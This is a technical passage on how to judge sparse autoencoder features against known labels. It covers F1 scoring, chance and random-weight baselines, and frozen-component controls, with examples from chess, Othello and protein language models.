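
Here $D$ is the set of test positions, $b(x)$ the real board and $\hat{b}_t(x)$ the predicted one. Read literally, the formula picks the best threshold separately for each test position, which requires knowing the real board. Using a single threshold for all positions would be a little stricter.

Suppose a knight stands on f3 in 4,900 positions, and five features each fire on a different fifth of them. Each feature fires 1,000 times, of which 980 are correct and 20 are false alarms. Its precision is 0.98 and its recall is 980/4,900 = 0.20, so

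$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.98 \times 0.20}{0.98 + 0.20} \approx 0.33.$$

Coverage uses only the best feature, so the knight contributes 0.33 to the average. Reconstruction uses all five features because each passes the 0.95 rule. Together they identify all 4,900 knights with at most 100 false positives. Recall is therefore 1 and precision is at least 0.98, so the F1 for this knight is about 0.99 or higher.

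An SAE could easily split a knight across features for different configurations. Karvonen and colleagues found many features for configurations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Such a feature has high precision but low recall for each piece. Whether the split is a fault depends on the purpose. Deleting the knight from the model's representation of the board by switching off one feature requires high coverage, but reconstruction is enough for checking whether the information survived in the dictionary. The model itself may also represent configurations, in which case a faithful SAE *should* have low coverage.

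Reconstruction also has weaknesses. It excludes a feature with a precision of 0.94, so a variable can have a fair detector and still score badly. For "the player to move can give check", the best single feature had an F1 of 0.54, but reconstruction reached only 0.27. Duplicate features also lower precision, because their false alarms add up while their correct detections overlap. If twenty features with a precision of 0.98 all detect the same 980 knights and each raises 20 different false alarms, the pooled precision is 980/1,380, or 0.71. A very large dictionary might also have features so narrow that each fits only a few positions. They would pass the precision rule on the games used to select them, and scoring on separate test games is meant to reveal this.

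### Variables that cover a region

Counting matches by amino acid can understate how well a feature detects part of a protein, a problem that does not arise in chess. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and many database labels cover a long stretch of the chain, called a domain. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained SAEs on ESM-2, a language model for proteins, and compared the features with 433 kinds of label from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. One feature fires on just two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains. It fired in all 45 of the test proteins with this domain and nowhere else, so its precision is 1. But the domain is hundreds of amino acids long, so recall counted by amino acid is 0.011 and F1 is about 0.02. An excellent detector of tyrosine recombinases would therefore be scored as a failure.

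Simon and Zou therefore count precision by amino acid and recall by domain:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{domains in which the feature fires at least once}}{\text{all domains with this label}}.$$

With this adjustment, the recombinase feature has a recall and an F1 of 1.0. The adjustment makes it possible to compare features and labels of different sizes, and it matches how biologists recognise many domains, by a few conserved positions.

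A feature can get a perfect score without marking where the domain begins or ends, and it may represent something much narrower than its label, such as two amino acids that matter for the chemistry. The label "tyrosine recombinase feature" would then describe when the feature fires but would be a poor description of what it represents. Counting precision in amino acids and recall in domains also makes the F1 score depend on how much of each domain the feature covers. With 45 domains of 180 amino acids each, a feature that fires once in every domain and 45 times elsewhere has a precision of 0.5, while one that fires on every amino acid of every domain and 45 times elsewhere has a precision of 0.99. Both have perfect recall and the same number of false alarms, but their F1 scores are 0.67 and nearly 1.

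The rule also makes it easier to score well by chance. If a label covers a quarter of all amino acids, in domains 200 amino acids long, a feature that fires at random on 2% of positions will hit 98% of the domains at least once. Its precision is 0.25, the label's share of all amino acids, so its F1 is 0.40. With ordinary recall, counted per amino acid, its F1 would be 0.04. This matters less for Simon and Zou because they only count a match when F1 is above 0.5. To reach that by chance, a label would have to cover more than a third of all amino acids, and few labels do.

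### What chance alone can score

The same arithmetic applies to any feature that is always on. If a variable is true in a share $p$ of cases, such a feature has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1 + p}.$$

Always predicting "true" gives an F1 of 0.02 for a variable that is true 1% of the time, 0.40 at 25%, and 0.95 at 90%. An F1 of 0.4 is therefore a strong result for the rarest of these variables but no better than always predicting "true" for one that is true a quarter of the time. Averaging F1 across variables that are true at different rates hides this difference.

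In a full game of Othello, the number of discs grows from 4 to 64, so on average a given square holds a disc of a given player's colour a little over a quarter of the time. A feature that was always on would therefore have an average F1 of up to about 0.42. The SAE that Karvonen and colleagues trained on an Othello model with random weights had a lower coverage, 0.27, presumably because sparse features are rarely on all the time. So the random-weights score isn't automatically the right zero point, and the always-on score is worth computing as well.

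Common variables inflate reconstruction scores too, since even an unrelated feature can pass the 0.95 rule if the variable is true 95% of the time. In chess, a feature that only tracks the move number will count as detecting many pieces that are still on their starting squares. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with an SAE on the first layer of the chess model, where probes find very little information about the board. Its reconstruction score was 0.52 when they counted pieces on their starting squares and 0.01 when they did not. They leave these pieces out of their main scores.

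Choosing the best of thousands of features also inflates scores. Suppose a variable is true in 5 of 1,000 positions, and a dictionary has 10,000 features that each fire at random on 5 positions. On average, two of these features will fire on two of the five true positions by chance, which gives them an F1 of 0.40. On new positions, the same features would average 0.005. The remedy is to choose features on one set of data and score them on another. Simon and Zou divided 50,000 proteins into two halves, chose the best feature for each label on one half and reported its score on the other. They also dropped rare labels, keeping only those with more than 10 domains or more than 1,500 amino acids in the first half. Such a split is still imperfect if close evolutionary relatives end up in both halves. Karvonen and colleagues describe separate games for reconstruction, but their definition of coverage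 has no such split. With 1,000 games, this should hardly matter for common pieces, but it could matter for rare ones.

Researchers also select among whole SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 for each game, and their headline figures are the best among these. Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs per layer on the real model but tried only 6 settings per layer on their randomised one, whereas a fair control would get as many attempts as the real model.

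A permutation test can account for both base rates and selection. Researchers shuffle the labels, repeat the whole search for the best feature, and record the score. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026), a study of models of gene activity, made 120 to 200 shuffles of the labels recording which genes regulate which others. A stricter version swapped labels only between pairs of genes that had about equally correlated activity and similar numbers of connections, so that a method couldn't succeed by detecting correlation alone. The choice of comparison was among the choices that most affected the study's results. The equivalent in chess would be to swap labels only between positions at the same move number.

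### Models with random weights

A permutation test shuffles the labels to estimate the score expected by chance, but it doesn't show how much of the real score comes from the input and how much from what the model has learned. To measure that, researchers randomise the model's weights, train new SAEs on its activations, and repeat the scoring.

On chess, this control clearly separates the trained model from the random one for the board as a whole. Coverage was 0.11 and reconstruction 0.01 on the random model, against 0.48 and 0.85 on the trained one. The separation is less consistent for individual variables. The best feature for "the player to move can give check" had an F1 of 0.54 on the trained model and 0.52 on the random one. An always-on feature would also get 0.52 if a check were available in 35% of positions, so the SAE may have found nothing about checks. Averages hide cases like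 this, so controls are much more useful when researchers report them for each variable.

Simon and Zou randomised ESM-2 by shuffling the values within each set of weights. SAEs trained on the shuffled model had no features that matched the Swiss-Prot labels, but hundreds that each matched a single type of amino acid. The type of amino acid is part of the input, so a network can pass it on without having learned anything. Matching a variable of this kind therefore can't show that an SAE has found something the model computes.

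Heap and colleagues found the same problem in language models, where description scores for randomised Pythia models were close to those for the trained originals. They randomised the models in three ways: redrawing all the weights, redrawing everything except the vectors that represent individual words, or restoring the weights from before training. In a stricter control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each word's vector with random noise, drawn anew every time the word occurred. Description scores were then near chance. So the score depends on whether the activations preserve the identity of the words, which they can do even when the weights are random.

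A short derivation shows why. Suppose a word's vector is already a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ holds the strengths, most of them zero. A random layer that multiplies by a matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z.$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse strengths are the same, so an SAE can still find them. Real layers are not purely linear, but Heap and colleagues showed in small simulations that random non-linear networks can keep this structure and perhaps sharpen it. They leave open which effect explains the results in Pythia.

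Researchers discussed the finding in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, and most were unimpressed. One argued that the scores are similar because SAEs on random models still have features for single words, which are the easiest to describe and predict. Another quoted Anthropic's 2023 control experiment on a one-layer model with random weights, in which Anthropic's researchers found many single-word features but could make little sense of the others.

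Heap and colleagues also measured how widely a feature's activity spreads over different words. The spread stayed low in the randomised models, which supports this explanation. They also say that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones, so the disagreement is smaller than it looked. The commenters' explanation defends SAEs but not the score, which counts a feature for the word "file" as much as one for an abstract idea.

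Heap and colleagues suggest that board games behave differently because of sparsity. A given concept in language appears only rarely, and this sparsity tends to correspond to meaning, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily rare. Whatever the reason, the random-weights control is most useful for known variables that the model has to compute. Random weights usually give a low score on these variables, so a high score on the trained model is evidence of learning.

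### Neurons and probes

An SAE is also only worth training if its features match known labels better than the model's own neurons do. Simon and Zou put the neurons through the same steps as the SAE features, rescaling each neuron to run from 0 to 1 and passing it through a dummy SAE that leaves its input unchanged. At most 46 neurons in a layer matched any label, covering 15 kinds of label, while the best SAE had 2,548 matching features, covering 143 kinds.

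Two things favor the SAE in this comparison. First, a layer of this model has 320 neurons and the dictionary has 10,240 features, so the SAE gets 32 times as many chances to match a label. Counting the different labels matched is better than counting the matching features, though the extra chances raise that count too. Second, the rescaling treats a neuron's lowest value as "off". If a kind of domain drives a neuron strongly negative, the rescaled value is close to 0 and the neuron never counts as a detector for it. A fairer control would test each neuron twice, once for high values and once for low ones. This could narrow the gap of 15 to 143 but is very unlikely to close it.

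A supervised probe provides the upper end of the scale. It is trained on labels, so its score shows about how much a linear method can read from the activations. Linear probes reached an F1 of 0.98 for the chess board, so a much lower SAE score there can't be explained by information missing from the model's activations. The probes did less well on more complicated variables. Their F1 for forks was 0.68, so an SAE's score for forks should be compared with 0.68 rather than 1.

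A raw score is much easier to interpret alongside a floor and a ceiling. For "can give check", the SAE's best feature scores 0.54. The floor, from the random model, is 0.52 and the ceiling, from the probe, is 0.93, so the feature covers only about 5% of the distance between them.

Comparing probes with SAE features by F1 can be misleading. On the random chess model, the probe for "can give check" had an F1 of 0.19, far below the 0.52 of the best SAE feature, though it had about as much information to work with. The gap probably arises because a probe trained for accuracy predicts "no" in uncertain cases, which keeps its recall low, while the search for the best feature favours one that fires all the time. Setting the probe's threshold to maximise F1 would make the comparison fair.

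### Dictionaries that have hardly learned

All of these controls train the SAE without restrictions. Another option is to restrict the SAE and keep the trained model. Korznikov and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after showing on artificial activations that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right dictionary.

In the more realistic version of that synthetic test, TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9%. These percentages make the results look worse than they are because they count every direction equally, although some were active in one activation out of 16 and others in one out of 300,000. If an SAE recovers exactly the most frequent directions, then by a rough calculation the top 7 to 9% account for 50 to 60% of all the times any direction is active, and the top 43% for nearly 99%. Coverage also understates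 performance in this way, because it gives a rare variable as much weight as a common one. Equal weighting is right for some purposes, since a rare concept may be the one that matters.

That excuse doesn't apply to the simpler version, where the directions are equally common. TopK recovered almost all of them, while the other designs recovered almost none. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it fixes the number of active features for each activation, which leaves training less room to find some other solution.

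To make such tests more realistic, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) created *SynthSAEBench*, a larger test in which features are correlated and form hierarchies, so that a specific feature can be active only when a more general one is. They describe it as a lower bound, because a design that fails even when activations are sums of directions is unlikely to work on a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on it. With 100 active features, TopK explained 95% of the variance, and the average cosine similarity between a true direction and its closest dictionary vector was 0.83. BatchTopK explained 89%, with an average similarity of 0.49.

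For real activations there are no true directions to compare with, so Korznikov and colleagues built three deliberately crippled SAEs:

- The *frozen decoder* has random dictionary vectors that never change. Its encoder still learns when to use each one.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* lets the vectors move, but only as long as they keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
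- The *frozen encoder* has random encoder weights. Only the thresholds for firing and the dictionary vectors can adapt, so what a feature responds to is essentially random.

They trained these alongside ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, using 500 million word fragments, and compared them on standard tests. In the probing test, a classifier has to recognise a concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text, from only one or five features. Guessing scores 0.5. In the editing test, they transfer feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. The table shows the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 160 active features.

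| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but this is true only if we pick the best baseline separately for each test. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 in probing but does badly at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 in editing but loses 0.13 in probing with five features. In their own significance tests, with three training runs per SAE, the fully trained version came out ahead in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature and 20 of 30 for editing. SAEs with learned features therefore have an advantage over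 SAEs with random parts, though a worryingly small one.

Each test also needs its own reference score for a method that has no effect. An edit that changes nothing never alters the intended fact and always preserves the others, so it should score about 0.5. Measured from 0.5, the frozen decoder keeps only a quarter of the trained SAE's editing ability. At layer 19 of the same model, the fully trained SAE scored 0.51 and the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51, because hardly any of the edits worked.

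Noise explains part of the closeness in probing scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the standard tests five times on one unchanged SAE for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. For probing with one feature, two single scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE is 0.03, which is below that threshold. A newer version of the probing test uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and can detect differences of 0.004, so it would be better suited to comparing these baselines.

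### Which half of the SAE is random

Of the three baselines, the frozen encoder is the relevant control for coverage and board reconstruction. Precision and recall depend only on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder has a fully trained encoder, so its features could in principle fire on exactly the right positions even though their dictionary vectors are random. High scores for such an SAE on probing or written descriptions are therefore not very surprising. The frozen encoder did worst at probing with one feature, but its score of 0.64 is still well above guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results partly to the size of the dictionary, since some of 73,728 features will correlate with any concept by chance. They ran these baselines on language models, so their results don't show how a frozen encoder would score on chess or proteins.

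Chanin used a different control on the synthetic data of *SynthSAEBench* to separate when a feature fires from which vector it adds. He shuffled a trained SAE's dictionary vectors among its features. Each feature still fires at the same moments but adds the wrong vector, so a test of firing alone can't detect the damage. He also included a perfect SAE, built from 4,096 of the true directions and their exact strengths. This is a better ceiling than a probe because it is what the trained SAE was supposed to become, but it is only available where researchers made the activations themselves.

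The soft-frozen decoder is the hardest baseline to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that, at a cosine similarity limit of 0.8, the chance of any given true direction lying within reach of its 73,728 vectors is less than 1 in $10^{315}$. But the limit still allows a similarity of 0.6 with a true direction, which is a very strong signal because two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduced the possible similarity to 0.31 but lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68. So the results show that an SAE can do well on these tests with very inexact directions, but not that it can do well without learning any.

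Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs also stay close to their starting points. After 5% of training, one of their SAEs already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its dictionary vectors had barely moved. But this can't be true of SAEs in general. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 from different random starting points. On average, a feature had a match, meaning a vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it, in about 75% of the other SAEs. Suppose two vectors had each kept a similarity of 0.8 with unrelated starting points. Even if the rest of each vector pointed in the same learned direction, their similarity would be only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Most features in these SAEs must therefore have moved a long way towards directions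 determined by the data.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing the features that reappear damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable features. The unstable features mostly responded to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Reappearance is a useful check when there are no labels, but it can't replace them, because 96 SAEs with the same training objective can all be wrong in the same way.

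Random dictionaries do clearly worse than trained ones on at least one practical task. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE features to find corresponding entries in different collections, such as two databases of medical terms. As a control, it replaces the trained encoder with a random one that has the same number of features (131,072) and a similar average number active. The trained SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than this control on the biomedical tasks, on a scale where 1 means that the right match always comes first. The random encoder also scored lower than the model's plain activations. However, it was a weaker control than Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoder, which learned its thresholds. The random encoder used one threshold for all features, and 11% of them never fired on the sample used to set it.

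An SAE early in training can also serve as a control, since a sensible score should rise as training continues. Chanin saved copies of four SAEs at 28 points during training and ran the standard tests on each. Two of the tests measure the effect of removing the features most closely linked to a concept. When 500 features were removed, scores on these two tests fell as training progressed, so barely trained SAEs scored best.

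## How well sparse autoencoders recover the board in Othello and chess

Results for SAEs on board games range from almost complete failure to almost complete success. Some of the difference comes from better SAEs, and some from different rules for deciding when a feature matches a square.

### Nine features out of 180

Cao and colleagues cite an early report from 2024 in which an SAE found only 9 of 180 board features in an Othello model. The researchers trained their own eight-layer model and fitted linear probes for the three states (empty, "mine" and "theirs") of all 64 squares. They excluded the 12 variables for the four centre squares, which the probes predicted less reliably, leaving 180 that a linear method could find.

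The researchers judged features by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a feature is stronger in a randomly chosen position where the variable is true than in a randomly chosen position where it is false, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a useless feature and 1 for a perfect one. They counted a variable as found if a single feature had an AUROC above 0.9 for it.

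Sparse features are off most of the time, which makes this a demanding rule. If a feature is simply on or off, with recall $r$ and a false-alarm rate $q$ (the share of false cases in which it fires), then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + r - q}{2}.$$

A feature with no false positives still needs a recall above 0.8 to pass. In the earlier example, five features each detect a different fifth of the knights on f3. Each has an AUROC of about 0.6, so the knight counts as missed under this rule, although board reconstruction would be about 0.99.

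All nine features that passed showed whether a square was empty. This is easier to work out than colour, because it depends only on whether anyone has played there. The best colour feature scored 0.86, and it was for a corner, where discs never flip. Karvonen and colleagues leave empty squares out of their scores, so none of the nine would have counted as a match in their test.

The model and the SAE were also fairly weak. The model was trained on 640,000 games, compared with 20 million for the original Othello model, and about 5% of its predictions were illegal. The SAE had only 1,024 features, and its decoder had to reuse the encoder's weights. Without that restriction, and at earlier layers, the count rose to 33. In a follow-up on the same kind of model, an SAE trained with the standard sparsity penalty found 29 variables, and one with no sparsity penalty found 1. An SAE using a soft version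 of TopK, which shrinks the weaker features instead of switching them off, found 45. But the weak model can't be the whole explanation, because another group described very similar results on the original model.

### Most of the board, but rarely one feature per piece

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game, each on 300 million activations taken after the sixth layer. Their main list of variables covers the board position. It contains the 768 chess variables described earlier and, for Othello, 128 variables that each pair a square with "mine" or "theirs". A second list is about tactics and strategy, but only for chess, because the Othello model learned from random moves.

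The scores cover only positions just before White moves, because the features, like the probes, mostly track whether a piece is "mine" or "theirs". The table gives the best scores for the position.

| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
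| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Karvonen and colleagues give lower scores for the chess position, 0.41 and 0.67, when they break the results down by variable, and they do not explain the difference.

The reconstruction scores show that most of the information about the board survives in dictionary features that people can label, but the low coverage shows that it is rarely in one feature per piece and square. If the best chess features, with an F1 of 0.48, made no false alarms, each would detect about 32% of the cases it should and have an AUROC of only 0.66. An SAE could therefore reconstruct most of a chess position and still have no feature that passes the rule used in the 2024 report. Nobody has scored that report's SAE by reconstruction, so we can't say how much of its failure was due to the rule.

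The true Othello coverage is probably higher than the reported 0.52. Cao and colleagues, who reused the same scoring program, found that it leaves out the 64 "empty" variables but still divides by all 192, so a perfect SAE would score only 0.667. They kept the uncorrected scores to allow comparison with earlier ones, which implies that the 0.52 has the same error. Corrected, it would be 0.78, and the random-weights score would rise from 0.27 to about 0.41, almost exactly what features that are always on would get. If the chess score has the same error, correcting it would only raise the score from 0.48 to 0.52, because "empty" is just one of thirteen possible states for a chess square.

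Even the Othello coverage score of 0.78 should be compared with a baseline. Suppose a dictionary had 64 features that perfectly detected whether each square was occupied, but none that detected the disc's colour. About half of the discs belong to each player, so each feature would have a precision of about 0.5 and a recall of 1 for both "mine" and "theirs", which gives a coverage of 0.67. A large part of the Othello score could therefore come from features that don't distinguish the players. Reconstruction is much better evidence that the features encode colour, because it only uses features with a precision of at least 0.95.

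### Why an SAE might merge pieces

The SAE's training objective favors combining pieces that often occur together into one feature, even if the model represents them separately. Suppose the model has two directions at right angles, one for a pawn on e4 and one for a knight on f3, each present with strength 1. Two separate features reproduce the activation at a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions reproduces it equally well with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is only about $1.41\lambda$. The dictionary needs an extra entry for the combination, but a large dictionary has room for it.

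Low coverage may therefore reflect the penalty as much as the model. The SAEs didn't necessarily have too few active features to describe the board square by square. When Cao and colleagues picked the best setting for each of eight SAE designs on Othello, the average number of active features was 219, while one feature per disc would require at most 64.

Features can also group squares in ways that are not on the list. Karvonen and colleagues show a feature that fires for a knight on e2 when Black is to move and for a knight on e7 when White is to move. They suggest that it represents an opponent's knight on the e-file, one square in front of the opponent's back rank, which makes e2 and e7 the same place from the point of view of the player to move. If scored against "a knight stands on e7", this feature could look perfect on White's turns alone but would look half wrong on both players'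 turns. The labels "black" and "white" caused the same problem in Othello.

### Pins, forks and other tactics

The strategy list has 12 yes-or-no variables about the whole position, such as whether there is a pin (a piece that can't move without exposing the king behind it). It also has two sets of 64 variables, one for the squares the opponent threatens and one for the squares the player can move to. The table shows a selection. Its last column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows how much of the gap between the random-weights score and the probe's score the best feature closes.

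| Variable | Linear probe | Reconstruction | Best feature | Best feature, random weights | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 100% |
| An en passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 93% |
| The player can capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 68% |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 51% |
| The player may still castle | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 49% |
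| Legal destination squares | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 38% |
| Threatened squares | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 31% |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 19% |

The perfect score for check is less impressive than it seems, because chess notation marks a check with a plus sign and the model can read it from the text without working out the position. The result for en passant is more impressive. En passant is a pawn capture that is legal only immediately after an opponent's pawn has moved two squares and landed beside the player's own. The notation doesn't mark in advance that the capture is available, and the random-weights model is almost no help in detecting it.

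Some high scores reflect very little learning. The best feature for "the player to move has a queen" scores 0.96 on the trained model and 0.93 on the random-weights model. Castling scores are also fairly high on the random-weights model. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to patterns in the notation, since castling always appears as "0-0" or "0-0-0".

The SAE does not account for all of the poor results on pins and forks. Linear probes reach only 0.67 and 0.68 on them, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent these concepts linearly. They leave open whether it represents them at all. The label "there is a pin somewhere" also covers many different arrangements of pieces. One feature they found responds to moves that answer a diagonal check by creating a pin, anywhere on the board, so it fires for only a fraction of pins. If the dictionary had many such features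 for different kinds of pin, reconstruction would combine them and score well. It scores only 0.20, so the dictionary seems to have few precise pin features of any kind.

### Changing the sparsity penalty

The standard penalty on the sum of feature strengths pushes those strengths below the values that would give the best reconstruction, an effect researchers call *shrinkage*. Ideally, the penalty would depend only on how many features are active, but that number doesn't change smoothly, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly.

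Karvonen and colleagues introduced *p-annealing* to get closer to a count. The penalty at training step $s$ is

$$\lambda_s \sum_i f_i(x)^{p_s},$$

where $p_s$ starts at 1, which gives the standard penalty, and falls steadily to 0.2. At $p = 1$, a feature with strength 4 costs 16 times as much as one with strength 0.25. At $p = 0.2$, it costs only about 1.7 times as much. As $p$ approaches 0, every active feature costs the same.

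Starting with a low $p$ works badly because the loss has many local minima and training gets stuck in one. Starting with $p = 1$ lets training get close to a good solution before refining it. Lowering $p$ also changes the size of the penalty, so the training procedure readjusts $\lambda$ at each step, using the feature strengths from recent batches, to keep the total penalty about the same.

SAEs trained with p-annealing had better coverage than standard SAEs and about the same coverage as Gated SAEs, which compute whether a feature is on separately from how strong it is. Gated SAEs need 50% more computation each time they run. The two methods can be combined.

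In the example of the pawn and the knight, the sparsity penalty at $p = 0.2$ is 2 for two separate features and only 1.07 for the merged one. If anything, p-annealing should make the SAE more likely to merge pieces. Coverage rose with p-annealing anyway, so merging is unlikely to be the only thing that keeps it low.

SAEs with larger dictionaries also scored better on the board, although L0 and loss recovered showed no difference. These older measures were still useful, because coverage and reconstruction were both highest at the bend in the curve of loss recovered against L0, where extra active features stop improving the predictions much. Researchers already preferred SAEs from that region, so the board scores mainly help to choose between SAEs there that look equally good on the older measures.

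### Starting from the features

To measure coverage, researchers list variables and look for a feature that matches each one. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, instead started with the features and asked how many a simple rule can describe. Zhang trained a six-layer model on 6×6 Othello, then trained SAEs end to end, which rewards them for preserving the model's predictions. For each feature, Zhang fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about facts such as the state of a square or the last move. Zhang counted a feature as fully explained if the tree's predictions of when it fired had an F1 above 0.99.

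This was true of 35.8% of the SAE's features in the first layer and only 6.8% in the last. The share fell more steeply, from 58.1% to 1.8%, for *transcoders*, which use a sparse dictionary to imitate the computation in part of a layer instead of copying an activation. The threshold is very strict, and a single tree described over 70% of the features reasonably well. For another 13 to 20%, even a more powerful classifier failed, which suggests that the list of facts lacked something the features responded to.

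Zhang argues that the unexplained features reflect the model's own representations and not poor SAE training, because the model still gets 99.3 to 99.6% of legal moves right when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions. But an SAE trained end to end could preserve the predictions with features that the model doesn't use. Zhang also changed selected features in six experiments, covering the last move, the board state and the move history, and concluded that the model uses them. The experiments are good evidence for this, but they don't cover the unexplained features.

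He, Ge and colleagues (2024) make a weaker claim of success in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In a small Othello model with 128-dimensional activations, they report finding all the *types* of feature that probes had found. A few features for the state of particular squares would be enough to satisfy this claim, so it is compatible with the low count in the 2024 report and with low coverage.

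The main contribution of He and colleagues is a way to trace how features produce one another. They train a separate dictionary on the output of each part of each layer. In a language model, the attention part copies information between positions, and the contribution of an earlier feature $k$ at move $j$ to a later feature $Y$ at move $i$ is then

$$w_k \, A_{ij} \; e_Y^{\top} W_O W_V \, d_k.$$

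Here $w_k$ is the strength of the earlier feature and $d_k$ is its vector, $A_{ij}$ is the attention from move $i$ to move $j$, $W_O W_V$ is the matrix that transforms what is copied, and $e_Y$ is the encoder's weight vector for the later feature. The MLP, the other part of a layer, isn't linear. Its neurons multiply their input by a gate that depends on the input, so He and colleagues hold the gate at its current value and treat the rest as linear.

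This method can trace features such as "the last move was c1 and flipped the disc to its right" without rerunning the model for every possible cause. However, the approximation assigns no contribution to a feature that matters only by opening a gate. The tracing also doesn't test the contributions it assigns. To show that the model depends on a feature, researchers would still need to switch it off and rerun the model.

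### When the label is the problem

In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for features that track disc stability, a variable missing from the earlier lists. A disc is *stable* if neither player can flip it for the rest of the game. They trained SAEs at all eight layers of an Othello model and counted the features with an AUROC above 0.8 for the stability of some square. Most were in layers 2 to 4.

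The strongest results have a simpler explanation, which is that the features detect occupied corners. Two features in layer 2 reach an AUROC of 0.95, each for a different corner. A disc in a corner is always stable, so for corners "stable" and "occupied" are the same label. One of these features also scores well for the squares along the edge next to its corner, with AUROC falling from 0.91 to 0.85 as the squares get further away. We would expect this from a feature for an occupied corner, since edge discs usually become stable only after someone has taken the corner. Du and colleagues say that their stability features may be combinations of edge and corner features. The results also varied between two training runs.

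The labels also seem to be wrong for some discs. The stated rule counts any edge disc next to a stable disc as stable, whatever its colour. But if a white edge disc is next to a black corner disc, Black can still flip it by playing on its other side. A program that applies the rule exactly would still mislabel that white disc as stable.

Du and colleagues also conclude that SAEs separate the model's features better than linear probes do, partly because maps of the board look more orderly for the SAEs. The SAE maps count how often each square appears among the strongest features, whereas the probe maps count neurons whose weights point in a similar direction to a probe. Because the maps show different quantities, comparing them can't show which method is better.

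### Comparing good moves with bad ones

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) applied SAEs to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its network receives the board as input, so recovering the position would prove little. Poupart instead looked for concepts related to planning by starting from one position and comparing the board after a few good moves with the board after a few worse ones.

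The SAE's features come in two groups. *Common* features $c$ should be the same for both lines of play, and *differentiating* features $d$ should be active for only one of them. An extra term in the loss encourages this:

$$\|c^{+} - c^{-}\|_1 + \|d^{+} \odot d^{-}\|_1.$$

The plus and minus signs mark the two lines of play. The first part is zero when the common features match. The second part multiplies each differentiating feature's strength in one line by its strength in the other, so it is zero when none of these features is active in both.

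Some features look meaningful. One seems to respond to threats by a rook, and another to the protection of pieces. But Poupart chose these examples by hand and did not score the dictionary against a list of known variables. Other features responded to a single square or line of play, which suggests the SAE had memorised part of its data.

The one numerical test of the main idea gave a weak result. A linear probe trained to tell good lines from worse ones had an F1 of 0.566 with the differentiating features and 0.537 with the common ones. If the two kinds of line are equally frequent, as the pairing suggests, always answering "good" would give an F1 of 0.67. Precision, a fairer guide here, was 0.575 for the differentiating features, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The differentiating features contain very little information about which line is better, even though training included a term that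 rewarded this.

### Detecting illegal moves

A model that represents the position correctly may still break the rules for changing it, so Cao and colleagues examined the rules of Othello rather than the state of the board. They divided illegal moves into three kinds: moves to an occupied square, moves to an empty square that capture nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. They took activations after the layer they number 5 in the original model, which was trained on random games.

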